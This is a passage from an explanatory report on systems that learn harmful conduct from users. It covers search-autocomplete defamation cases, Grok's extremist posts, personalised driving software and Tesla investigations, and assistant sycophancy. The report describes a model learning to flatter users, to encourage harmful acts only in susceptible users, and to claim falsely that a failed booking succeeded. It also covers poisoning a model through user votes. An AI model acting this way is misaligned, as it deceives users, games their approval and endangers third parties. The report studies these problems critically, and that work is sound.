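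Scherer nevertheless sees problems with putting most of the blame on the teachers. It may be impossible to find out where a system learned something. If it learned from thousands of small contributions, holding any one contributor responsible seems unfair. Some people also teach a system bad behavior by accident, or without knowing that it is learning from them. He expects the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

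These problems are less serious in Tay's case, because many of its teachers knew what they were doing. They deserve blame, but that doesn't excuse Microsoft. In a 2008 paper, Miller and colleagues counted the people who train a system among those responsible for the harm it does. But for Quinn, there was a large practical difference between the teachers and Microsoft, because the teachers were a scattered crowd of Twitter users and only Microsoft could switch Tay off.

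### Search suggestions in the German courts

Google's autocomplete had raised the same problem several years earlier, without an organised attack. *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), judgment VI ZR 269/12 of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), concerned the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics. In May 2010 he found that when he typed his name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had no connection with either and that none of the search results showed one.

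The appeal court in Cologne had rejected his claim. It reasoned that a suggestion means only that earlier users typed these words together, or that the words appear on linked pages, and that this was true. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed. Google suggests the combinations that people have typed most often because they are likely to be useful, so searchers expect the words to be related. They would therefore understand this suggestion to mean that there was a factual link between the man and fraud. Searches by many people who are only asking whether such a link exists can thus lead a later user to believe that it does.

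The court also held that the suggestions were Google's own content. Users had typed the words, but Google's program had analysed their behaviour and formed the combinations, so Google could not rely on the legal protection for companies that only store or pass on other people's information.

The court then limited Google's duties. Developing the software was legitimate, and defamatory combinations arose only when users behaved in a certain way, so Google could be at fault only for failing to take precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the service impossible or unreasonably difficult to run, so Google's duty to check begins, in principle, when it learns of a violation. Once the affected person has pointed one out, Google must prevent such violations in future.

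The Bundesgerichtshof had assumed for the purposes of the appeal that the suggestions were false. It sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had breached its duty and whether it owed any money. Raab (2014) describes the outcome in *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries*. The founder had emailed Google about "Scientology" on 4 May 2010, and Google replied nine days later that the suggestions were automatic and that it could not change them on request. The Cologne court granted an injunction over that word. The claim over "Betrug" failed because Google had removed it quickly. The court awarded no compensation because it did not consider Google seriously at fault.

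The founder waited almost four years for a final order about one word, which Google had stopped suggesting in May 2010 after an interim injunction. The order protects him if Google suggests the word again, but does nothing about customers who saw either suggestion before he complained.

### Trkulja v Google

According to Castelan (2018), in *Case Law, Australia, Trkulja v Google LLC, The return of Trkulja*, Milorad (Michael) Trkulja won A$200,000 from Google in 2012 over search results that linked him to Melbourne's criminal underworld, and A$225,000 from Yahoo over a similar claim. That December he complained to Google again, this time about image results and autocomplete predictions, and the resulting case reached Australia's highest court.

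The High Court of Australia's *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018) lists the predictions. Typing "michael trk" produced "michael trkulja criminal" and "michael trkulja underworld", among others. Some predictions paired his name with "lawyer", "google" or "yahoo", which suggests that people had begun searching for his lawsuits. In January 2013 Google blocked some of the predictions on its Australian site, without admitting fault, but it refused to remove the images.

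When Trkulja sued, Google asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial. The first judge refused, but Victoria's Court of Appeal sided with Google. It thought that anyone using a search engine would know that a machine had assembled the results, and would not take them to mean that Trkulja was a criminal. The High Court of Australia unanimously reversed this decision. It held that people vary in how well they understand a search engine, and that a jury could reasonably find that an ordinary user would connect Trkulja with crime.

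The High Court also criticised the Court of Appeal for relying on Google's written evidence about how its system works, which Trkulja had had no real chance to challenge. The Court of Appeal had accepted from this evidence that a searcher's earlier searches strongly influence the predictions. If so, Trkulja's neighbours might have seen different predictions from the ones he saw, and he could not have known what they were. The High Court said nobody could be certain how far Google was involved in producing its results until Google had handed over documents. Anyone who tries to prove what a pooled system learned, and from whom, faces the same difficulty.

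The court decided only that Trkulja's claim could go ahead. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the court did not determine whether Google would necessarily count as a publisher of its search results. It also left open whether Google could plead innocent dissemination, a defence for distributors who did not know, and had no reason to know, that they were passing on defamatory material.

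### What a wrongly named person can obtain

Someone who finds a false suggestion beside their name can now start by reporting it. Google said in a submission on Australian law reform that its policies prohibit predictions that associate named individuals with disparaging terms, and that anyone can report a violation.

In Germany, a report also puts Google on notice, which gives it a legal duty to act. *Google deletes terms from the autocomplete function*, by LHR, a law firm that represents claimants, says that Google deleted suggestions at the firm's request soon after the 2013 judgment. Deletion may be incomplete, however. In another of the firm's cases, LHR reports, the suggestions came back when someone typed "b" after the first search word, and a Cologne court granted an injunction. A claimant in Germany can thus get a suggestion removed and prevent its return, but the 2014 ruling shows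 that compensation is harder to get.

Damages are possible in Australia, though the law has since become more favourable to search engines. In a later case, *Google LLC v Defteros*, a High Court majority held that Google did not publish a defamatory article merely by linking to it, according to the legal directory Chambers. Australian governments then agreed on an exemption for search engines. According to Conventus Law, the draft exemption excluded autocomplete suggestions, so Google could not use it to defend them. New South Wales set the reforms to start on 1 July 2024. They also include a new innocent dissemination defence for online intermediaries, according to Bar News' *Defamation Act reforms* (2024). A bill introduced by the Queensland Government (2025) would adopt the same changes.

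The woman who wanted the builder's phone number read the word "fraud" before she had searched for anything, because Google suggested it. Google had objected to the distinction between terms that users type and terms that it suggests, because both lead to the same results. That is a fair point only about the results page.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation differed from the one given for Tay, although the episodes looked similar. In the apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed outdated code in an update for making Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Wccftech quotes xAI as saying the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and reports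 that the update was active for 16 hours.

If that is right, Grok did not learn its extremism through pooled training. It picked up the tone of the posts it read while writing its replies, much as an assistant adapts to the earlier part of a conversation. But strangers had written these posts, and many of them presumably did not intend to influence a chatbot. xAI could stop the behaviour by removing the code, without retraining the model.

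xAI's own instructions to Grok also played a part. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that they included one to "tell it like it is". PolitiFact quotes Musk as saying instead that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. All three explanations come from xAI or its owner, and all may be partly true. They make Grok a mixed case, in which users supplied much of the content and xAI decided how readily the bot would echo it.

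Users also helped to correct Grok. In its first statement, which appears in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI credited the millions of people on X with helping it update the model quickly. They could help because Grok's posts were public. If a chatbot says the same things in private conversations, the people it insults will probably never find out.

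### A few users' ratings

Tay's users could see at once whether they were succeeding, whereas someone who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an assistant's answer sees no effect. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers still changed what a language model said to other people after further training on those votes. The changes included made-up facts, fake financial news and computer code with security flaws.

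Each of these could harm outsiders, such as a company named in a false news story or the customers of a business that runs the flawed code. But the researchers carried out the training themselves, so they did not show that anyone has done this to a commercial assistant. A company that trains on very many ratings and screens out suspicious ones would be harder to influence. Judging by the arithmetic above, obscure subjects would still be the most vulnerable, because there are few honest ratings to outweigh the dishonest ones.

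Ratings can also change a model for everyone when nobody means any harm, as in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which a later section discusses. In either case, the German court's remedy for search suggestions would be hard to apply. Google can block a specific word beside a specific name, and even then it once missed a variant that needed only one more letter. A language model can express the same falsehood in many different sentences, and the person it concerns would first have to find out that the model was producing it.

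## Cars that adapt to their drivers

Kia's and Genesis' cruise controls learn from one driver instead of many. Researchers have published several methods for adapting a car to its driver. Some copy the driver's actions, while others estimate a driving style that engineers can then adjust.

### Copying recorded driving

The simplest method is imitation. Engineers record what a driver did in many situations and adjust a model until it predicts the same actions. In *Situation Awareness for Driver-Centric Driving Style Adaptation*, Haselberger, Stuhr and colleagues (2024) applied this to a driver's position in the lane. They first trained a neural network to predict the car's distance from the lane centre, using camera images from over 16 hours of one test driver's journeys. The training reduced the average squared difference between the predicted and measured distances. They then froze the part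 of the network that interprets images and fitted only the last stage to each of five other drivers.

In one version, the last stage was a small neural network. In another, the system sorted images into groups of similar situations and stored the driver's average lane position for each group. A car could learn this way that its owner keeps further right when a lorry is approaching. The small network did well at first but, unlike the stored averages, lost some of what it had learned when the researchers trained it in instalments, which is how a car would have to learn on the road.

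The method's score depended on how closely its predicted lane position matched the driver's own. It scored better than fixed driving styles, such as always staying in the centre. But the score doesn't account for how lane position affects cyclists at the edge of the road. If a driver habitually passes cyclists closely, a model that does the same scores better than one that gives them more room.

Sorting driving situations into groups could help protect people outside the car, because the maker could turn off adaptation in some groups. Haselberger and colleagues suggest this kind of control, though not specifically for this purpose. A maker might let the car learn its owner's lane position on a motorway but not on a street with a cycle lane.

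### Inferring what the driver wants

A system that only imitates its driver has little basis for choosing what to do in a situation the driver never faced. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to address this by inferring the driver's goals. It starts with the driver's behaviour and finds a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice, whereas the reinforcement learning that Cursor uses starts with a reward.

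*A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to recordings of ordinary driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. It divides speed into five bands and distance to the car ahead into five, giving 25 possible states. The reward is R(s,a) = Σ ωₘφₘ(s,a), where φₘ is 1 if the car is in state *m* and 0 otherwise, and ωₘ is the weight the driver seems to give that state. One driver's largest weight was on travelling at 28 to 33 m/s (about 63 to 74 mph) and 24 to 48 metres behind the next car.

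The researchers learned weights for 42 drivers and sorted them into four groups, one of which liked high speeds and short distances. A new driver may not have enough data for his own set of weights, so the system gives him those of the group he most resembles. In a test with only seven drivers, it picked the right group for six of them (85.7%), from as few as six stretches of driving.

When Sheng and colleagues tested a simulated cruise control, they accounted for the people in the car ahead only through a penalty for coming within 2 metres of that car. At 28 m/s a car covers 2 metres in about 0.07 seconds, so the penalty does little more than discourage a collision that is already happening. The simulated car mostly stayed 24 to 48 metres behind because the learned reward favoured that range.

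The study did not measure the effect on pedestrians or cyclists. It used only recordings at 18 m/s (40 mph) or more, which leaves out most streets where people walk. The reward also has no term for anyone except the driver and the car ahead. A driver may care a great deal about pedestrians, but the system could learn this only if that concern changed his speed or following distance on fast roads.

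### Moving a driver's style towards caution or aggression

Both of these methods are meant to reproduce the driver's style. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) is designed to start from that style and then change it. It represents a style as three numbers, which form a point *z* in a three-dimensional space. A neural network uses this point to predict how fast the driver will go, how far behind other cars he will stay and when he will change lanes. Training moves the point until the predictions fit his driving.

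Another part of the network uses *z* to predict how aggressive the driver rated himself on a questionnaire scored from 11 to 55. This prediction, S(z), rises fastest in the direction of its gradient, ∇S(z). The researchers made a car more aggressive by moving its driver's *z* in that direction until the predicted score had risen by 15 points, and more cautious by moving it the opposite way. Conventional controllers then drove the car, with limits on how close it could get to the one ahead.

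Schrum and colleagues trained the system on 30 people and tested it on 24 others in a simulator that moves like a car. Everyone drove in light traffic on a highway with a 55 mph limit. The copies matched people's speeds with 93.6% accuracy and the time gap they left to the next car with 80.2% accuracy. Average speeds ranged from 54.5 mph at the cautious end of the scale to 78.6 mph at the aggressive end, which is 23.6 mph over the limit.

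After each ride, participants rated the car's competence and intelligence, their trust in it and their own discomfort. The researchers also measured the space the car left for other vehicles, including the one behind when it pulled back into a lane. That space shrank as the car drove more aggressively. Of the three studies, this one came closest to measuring an effect on outsiders, but Schrum and colleagues used the gaps to describe driving style. They did not estimate the danger to anyone, and their simulated highway had no pedestrians.

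The shortest distance that drivers left to the car ahead was not significantly related to where they fell on the aggression scale. Schrum and colleagues think this is because impatient drivers could overtake instead of following closely. Whatever the reason, turning down a car's aggression on this scale may not fully protect other people, because the car would drive more slowly and change lanes less often but might still follow as closely as its owner does.

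### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Personalised driving is easiest to justify if people like being driven the way they drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they do on 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24. Each drove a simulated 9.6-mile route using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, a simulated autonomous car drove them along parts of the same route in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive style. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering in the participants' own style so that they would not recognise it.

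The researchers scored each driving style's defensiveness using measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. On average, participants preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one of the four driving tasks.

But they didn't realise this. In each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (0.86), but much less with that of their actual driving (0.40). Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

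The preference for caution was significant in only two of the four tasks. In a lane-changing task on the expressway, several participants had left more room than the defensive car did, and the style they chose was on average more aggressive than their own. One of them rode in a car that drove in their own style and said it left more room than they would have. The experiment was also small, and the simulator didn't move, which may have made it harder to judge speed.

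MAVERIC partly tested the result with a moving simulator and participants from outside a university. More than a quarter of the 24 people preferred the cautious version to a copy of their own driving, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to rate the cautious version higher. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to find the aggressive version more intelligent, competent and trustworthy than the copy. This last finding contradicts an earlier study, cited by Schrum and colleagues, in which aggressive drivers preferred defensive driving especially strongly. Schrum and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and 24 people are too few to settle the question.

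Basu's result gives even a maker that cares only about its customers a reason not to copy their driving. If a customer drives more aggressively than he likes to be driven, copying him makes the ride worse for him and more dangerous for other people. In the earlier model, the car is past the peak of b(a), so a more cautious car would benefit everyone. The maker could find that peak by asking him to rate different driving styles as a passenger. Basu and colleagues recommend using other kinds of guidance from users as well as their driving.

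Passenger ratings would not fully protect people outside the car. Passengers want comfort as well as safety, and their comfort can conflict with a pedestrian's safety. Rolling slowly through a stop sign is smoother than stopping, and gentle braking is more pleasant than the hard braking that a pedestrian may need. If Schrum's finding about fast drivers holds up, some of the most dangerous drivers would also ask for a car that drives more aggressively than they do.

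### What five miles an hour can do

Speed and following distance are among the main things these systems learn. Both affect whether a car can stop for somebody in the road, and small differences in either matter more than one might expect.

A car's stopping distance is d = ut + u²/2a, where *u* is its speed, *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the braking rate. Suppose a car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) it travels 6.7 metres before the brakes take effect and 12.8 metres while braking, so it stops in about 19.5 metres.

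At 35 mph (15.6 m/s) the same car travels 7.8 metres before braking, which leaves 11.7 metres to the point where the slower car stopped. Its speed there is √(15.6² − 2 × 7 × 11.7), or about 9 m/s. It would hit a pedestrian standing just beyond that point at about 20 mph, whereas the slower car would not reach her.

| Speed before braking | Stopping distance | Speed at the point where the 30 mph car stops |
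|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 20 m | 0 mph |
| 33 mph | 23 m | 15 mph |
| 35 mph | 25 m | 20 mph |
| 40 mph | 32 m | 29 mph |

The extra 5 mph leads to a 20 mph impact because braking removes energy at a steady rate per metre, and energy depends on the square of speed. In the distance a car needs to brake from 30 mph to a stop, the same brakes can slow a car from 35 mph only to √(35² − 30²), or 18 mph. This is true however good the brakes are. The faster car also travels further during the reaction time, which adds the other 2 mph. With a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the impact speed would be nearly 24 mph.

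The same formula applies to following distance, the setting that Kia's cruise control learns. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph when the one in front swerves, revealing a pedestrian 6 metres beyond where its rear bumper was. If the second car was 1.5 seconds behind, it is 26 metres from her and can stop with more than 6 metres to spare. If it had learned to follow 0.8 seconds behind, it is less than 17 metres away and hits her at about 14 mph. These gaps are illustrative, not measurements from a Kia.

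In *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of severe injury was 10% at an impact speed of 16 mph, 25% at 23 mph and 50% at 31 mph. The risk of death reached 10% at 23 mph and 50% at 42 mph. The pedestrian in the example, hit at 20 mph, would therefore have between a 10% and a 25% chance of severe injury and a less than 10% chance of dying. Risk also rose with age, so that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faced about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

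Tefft's estimates come from American crashes in the 1990s and may be too low for a large modern pickup truck or SUV. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported in 2024 that injury risk rises more steeply with speed when the vehicle has a taller front.

### Tesla's rolling stops and speed profiles

Tesla's cars are the best-documented commercial example of cars behaving like impatient drivers. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because their Full Self-Driving software (FSD) could roll through stop signs. The recall followed meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

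According to Tesla's recall report, the function worked only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, with good visibility and no relevant vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. The driver also had to enable the function in FSD's settings. Tesla removed the function with a software update.

Tesla designed the rolling stop, and drivers selected it. Engineers wrote the speed threshold and the list of conditions, which were the same for every car. Because many people roll through stop signs, the cars may have looked as though they had picked up the habit from their owners. But a car that had learned from its owner would have rolled through only if its owner drove that way.

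Tesla told the regulator that it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter that there had been no safety issue because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. A car can stop almost at once at 2 mph, so the danger was probably small. However, Tesla's condition protected only people its cameras had detected, while a stop sign also protects people an approaching driver has failed to see.

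Tesla also designed the speed profiles in its current software, which range from Sloth to Mad Max, and drivers choose between them. Tesla brought back the Mad Max name in October 2025, and NHTSA said that month that it was in contact with the company about it. If a driver's choice of profile raised the car's speed on a 30 mph street to 35 mph, a pedestrian would face the extra danger calculated above.

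Drivers may have taught FSD in a less direct way. Tesla trains its driving software on recordings from customers' cars and uses historical data from other Teslas to set speed. In a 2025 post, which appears in Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Tesla said that a trial taxi service for employees was also helping to develop FSD's neural networks. Bad habits could spread to every car through this pooled learning. But none of the recall or investigation documents described here links a particular violation to pooled learning, or shows that an individual Tesla became more aggressive because its owner was.

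### The federal investigation into traffic violations

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires. The incidents injured 23 people and killed nobody. Most of the reports describe cars running red lights or changing into oncoming lanes. In six cases, the car ran a red light at a junction and crashed into other vehicles.

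Several of the incidents took place at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since fixed the problem there. That pattern suggests a fault in software or map data that the cars shared. If individual owners had taught their cars to run red lights, the violations would probably have been spread across the places those owners drove. A fault in a shared model could still have come from learning pooled across many drivers.

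In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA asked for 33 details about each incident, including the software version, the map version and the time between the first alert and the violation. These details did not include the speed profile, although the vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested may show it. Without the speed profile, nobody can tell whether a driver had chosen a faster driving style before the car broke the law.

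According to a record published by NHTSA (2026), Tesla asked for more time in January 2026 because it was answering two other large requests at the same time and a keyword search for traffic violations had turned up thousands of irrelevant records, 8,313 of which staff still had to check by hand. NHTSA extended the deadline for the affected questions to 23 February 2026. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the investigation among other regulatory actions but reported no outcome. These documents contain no NHTSA announcement of a recall or defect finding from the investigation.

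Tesla generally answers such complaints by saying that FSD only assists the driver, who has to pay attention at all times. NHTSA agrees that the driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic law, but it is investigating whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver can't prevent a violation. A Florida jury partly rejected a similar defence in the Benavides case, which concerned Tesla's older Autopilot system and is discussed in a later section.

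The defence also depends on drivers paying attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on, which would mean that nobody was supervising the car. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

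### Harm to people outside the car

A separate investigation provides better evidence of harm to a pedestrian. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining how FSD performs when its cameras have poor visibility (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). One of the crashes that prompted the investigation killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that often comes before a recall. NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time to respond.

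Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, including the pedestrian's death. Tesla updated the detection system after the death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to further analysis. Sun glare blinds a camera no matter who owns the car, so the fault is in the design rather than in anything the car learned from its driver.

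Children are most at risk in another case. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which carry paying passengers, drive too fast near schools. The agency opened the case on 9 October 2026 and estimates that it covers about 1,000 vehicles. It lists four incidents and no crashes. The agency has not yet begun a defect investigation and, according to UA.News, has until around 21 January 2027 to decide whether to do so. A robotaxi has no regular driver to copy, so any speeding is unlikely to come from per-user learning. Tesla could have designed the behaviour, or the software could have learned it from many people's driving.

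Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish news report, says that Tesla has promised a stricter limit in Europe, where its cars will drive no more than 10% over the speed limit. On a 30 mph street, that would allow 33 mph. In the earlier calculation, a car travelling at that speed would still be moving at 15 mph at the point where a car obeying the limit had stopped. The report also says that a Tesla drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen, but this suggests a failure to recognise the road layout more than a driver's habit.

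Tesla's data recorded driver assistance as engaged in three recent fatal crashes in the United States. A Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). A Model Y turning left in Batavia killed a teacher (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*). A third car crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a school board member (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Knowing that the assistance was engaged is not enough to show whether a car failed because of its design, a profile the driver had chosen or something it had learned.

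Sometimes the driver's own action explains a crash better than anything the car has learned. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes the death of a 76-year-old woman when a Model 3 crashed into her family's home in Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot. The woman who died was a third party, but the crash did not result from behavior the car had learned from anyone.

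### The missing test

The cars that best fit the definition of taught conduct, such as those with Kia's and Genesis' learning cruise controls, are therefore not the ones with the most crash evidence. Toyota has supported research on personalised driving. It helped to fund Sheng's study, and two of MAVERIC's authors worked at the Toyota Research Institute. But none of the studies or investigations above compares how often adapted and unadapted cars hit pedestrians or cyclists, or how much room the cars leave them.

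That comparison would be hard to make from crash records. Someone who drives aggressively probably has more crashes whether or not his car learns from him, so a high crash rate among cars with aggressive settings would not prove that the learning caused the crashes.

Researchers could use a simulator to separate the effect of the system's learning from the effect of the driver. They could have cautious and aggressive drivers each train a copy of the same system, then send every copy, along with an untrained one, down the same street as a simulated child steps off the kerb. The difference in impact speed between each trained copy and the untrained one would show how much that driver's training had changed the danger. Schrum and colleagues already had most of what this experiment needs, including a way to make a driver's car more or less aggressive while holding some other features of the driver's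 style constant. They would have had to replace the highway with a street with pedestrians, and record what happened to the child as well as how the passenger felt about the ride.

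## Assistants that learn to agree, and the people their users harm

A chat assistant usually affects outsiders through what its user does next, whereas a car that follows too closely endangers a pedestrian directly. Suppose the man who complains about his sister asks whether he was right to leave her out of a family holiday. If the assistant says he was, he may never apologise. His sister doesn't see the conversation, so she can't correct his account of the quarrel or rate the answer.

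*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or of other people's interests. Assistants can learn it in training, because people tend to rate agreement highly and developers train on those ratings. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes a category called "value-level sycophancy", which means taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the circumstances. This kind is the most likely to hurt the sister, because many family quarrels don't depend on a fact that an assistant could get wrong.

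### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

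An extra signal can change which reply scores higher. In a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks average 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the clicks have weight λ and the main signal has weight 1 − λ, the candid reply's total score is 0.8 − 0.3λ and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3λ. The flattering reply scores higher once λ exceeds one third, so a maker that raised λ from 0.3 to 0.4 would get a flattering model without intending to.

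OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small number of users had tried it and liked it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so it had much the same weakness as the training. If users' approval had pushed the model towards flattery, more of their approval was unlikely to reveal the problem.

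By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it couldn't undo whatever people had done over the weekend on the newer model's advice.

OpenAI's post is unusually direct evidence that users' ratings helped make a commercial assistant more sycophantic, because OpenAI trained the assistant. But the company wrote only that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, and the post doesn't compare the model trained with and without them or report any harm to third parties. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, not people like a man looking for reassurance about his sister. OpenAI has since promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to hold back a launch.

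### Training that singles out susceptible users

Half a year before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this kind of training could go much further. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users played by other language models, and these users gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the model towards the replies that got a thumbs-up and away from the others, and repeated the process with the new version.

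In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a strong urge to do something harmful, in some cases an act such as theft or violence that would have hurt other people. The users gave positive feedback when the chatbot supported the urge, and within a few rounds it was encouraging them to act on it. In another setting, users were undecided about a harmful act, and the chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences. In a third, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

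A model can be expected to learn to please users who all reward the same thing, so the researchers made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting respond well to encouragement, while the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to use background information in the conversation to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the susceptible 2% and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, a model that gives everyone good advice, pleasing 98% of users and annoying 2%, averages 0.96. One that encourages everyone averages −0.96. One that can tell the two groups apart earns the highest reward, an average of 1, by treating them differently. This raises average approval by only 0.04 over giving everyone good advice, which a company watching its overall ratings might not notice. The effect on people around a susceptible user could be much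 larger.

Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as before on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, this improved the benchmark scores but did little to change the behaviour. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk people out of travelling.

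The experiment used simulated users, and the susceptible ones were easier to identify than real ones would be. The researchers had asked for background details implying that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, although they report that the result held when they didn't tell the model this. They saw similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are old and small by present standards. Williams and colleagues showed that ratings can teach a model to target particular people, but not that any company's product does this.

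### What memory adds

A model can't adjust its behaviour to a susceptible user unless it can recognise one. A model without memory has only what the user has typed in the current chat, whereas an assistant with memory may have months of personal details.

Memory can also turn a user's opinion into a premise. Suppose the man tells his assistant in March that his sister is jealous of him, the assistant agrees, and the system saves a note that she is jealous. In June he asks what she meant by a short reply to a message. The assistant uses the note to explain her reply as jealousy, and he takes its answer as independent support for what he already believed. His sister cannot find or correct the note. This example is hypothetical, but products already on sale have the memory features it requires.

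Measurements of memory's effect on sycophancy are mixed, and the effect evidently depends on the model and how it remembers. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in models trained to be helpful and safe. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it was poor at building profiles, and adding context about the user didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1.

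It also matters whether the assistant is agreeing with this user in particular or becomes more agreeable whenever it has information about a user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sets up a comparison that could separate the two. A model answers the same question with no information about the user, with a one-paragraph description of the user, and with a description of somebody as different as possible. If only the correct description increases agreement, the model is tailoring its answer to the user, but if the wrong one does too, any profile is enough to increase agreement.

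Agents that write their own memories carry a further risk, because an error can persist after the conversation that produced it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) measures this lasting sycophancy. It recommends testing filters on what an agent may save and rules about when it may use a memory, while checking how much useful personalisation remains. For example, a filter might let an agent save that a user has a sister but not that she is jealous, which is the user's opinion of her.

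### Advice about a quarrel

The best evidence that sycophancy changes how people treat others comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of what a user had done or proposed to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did.

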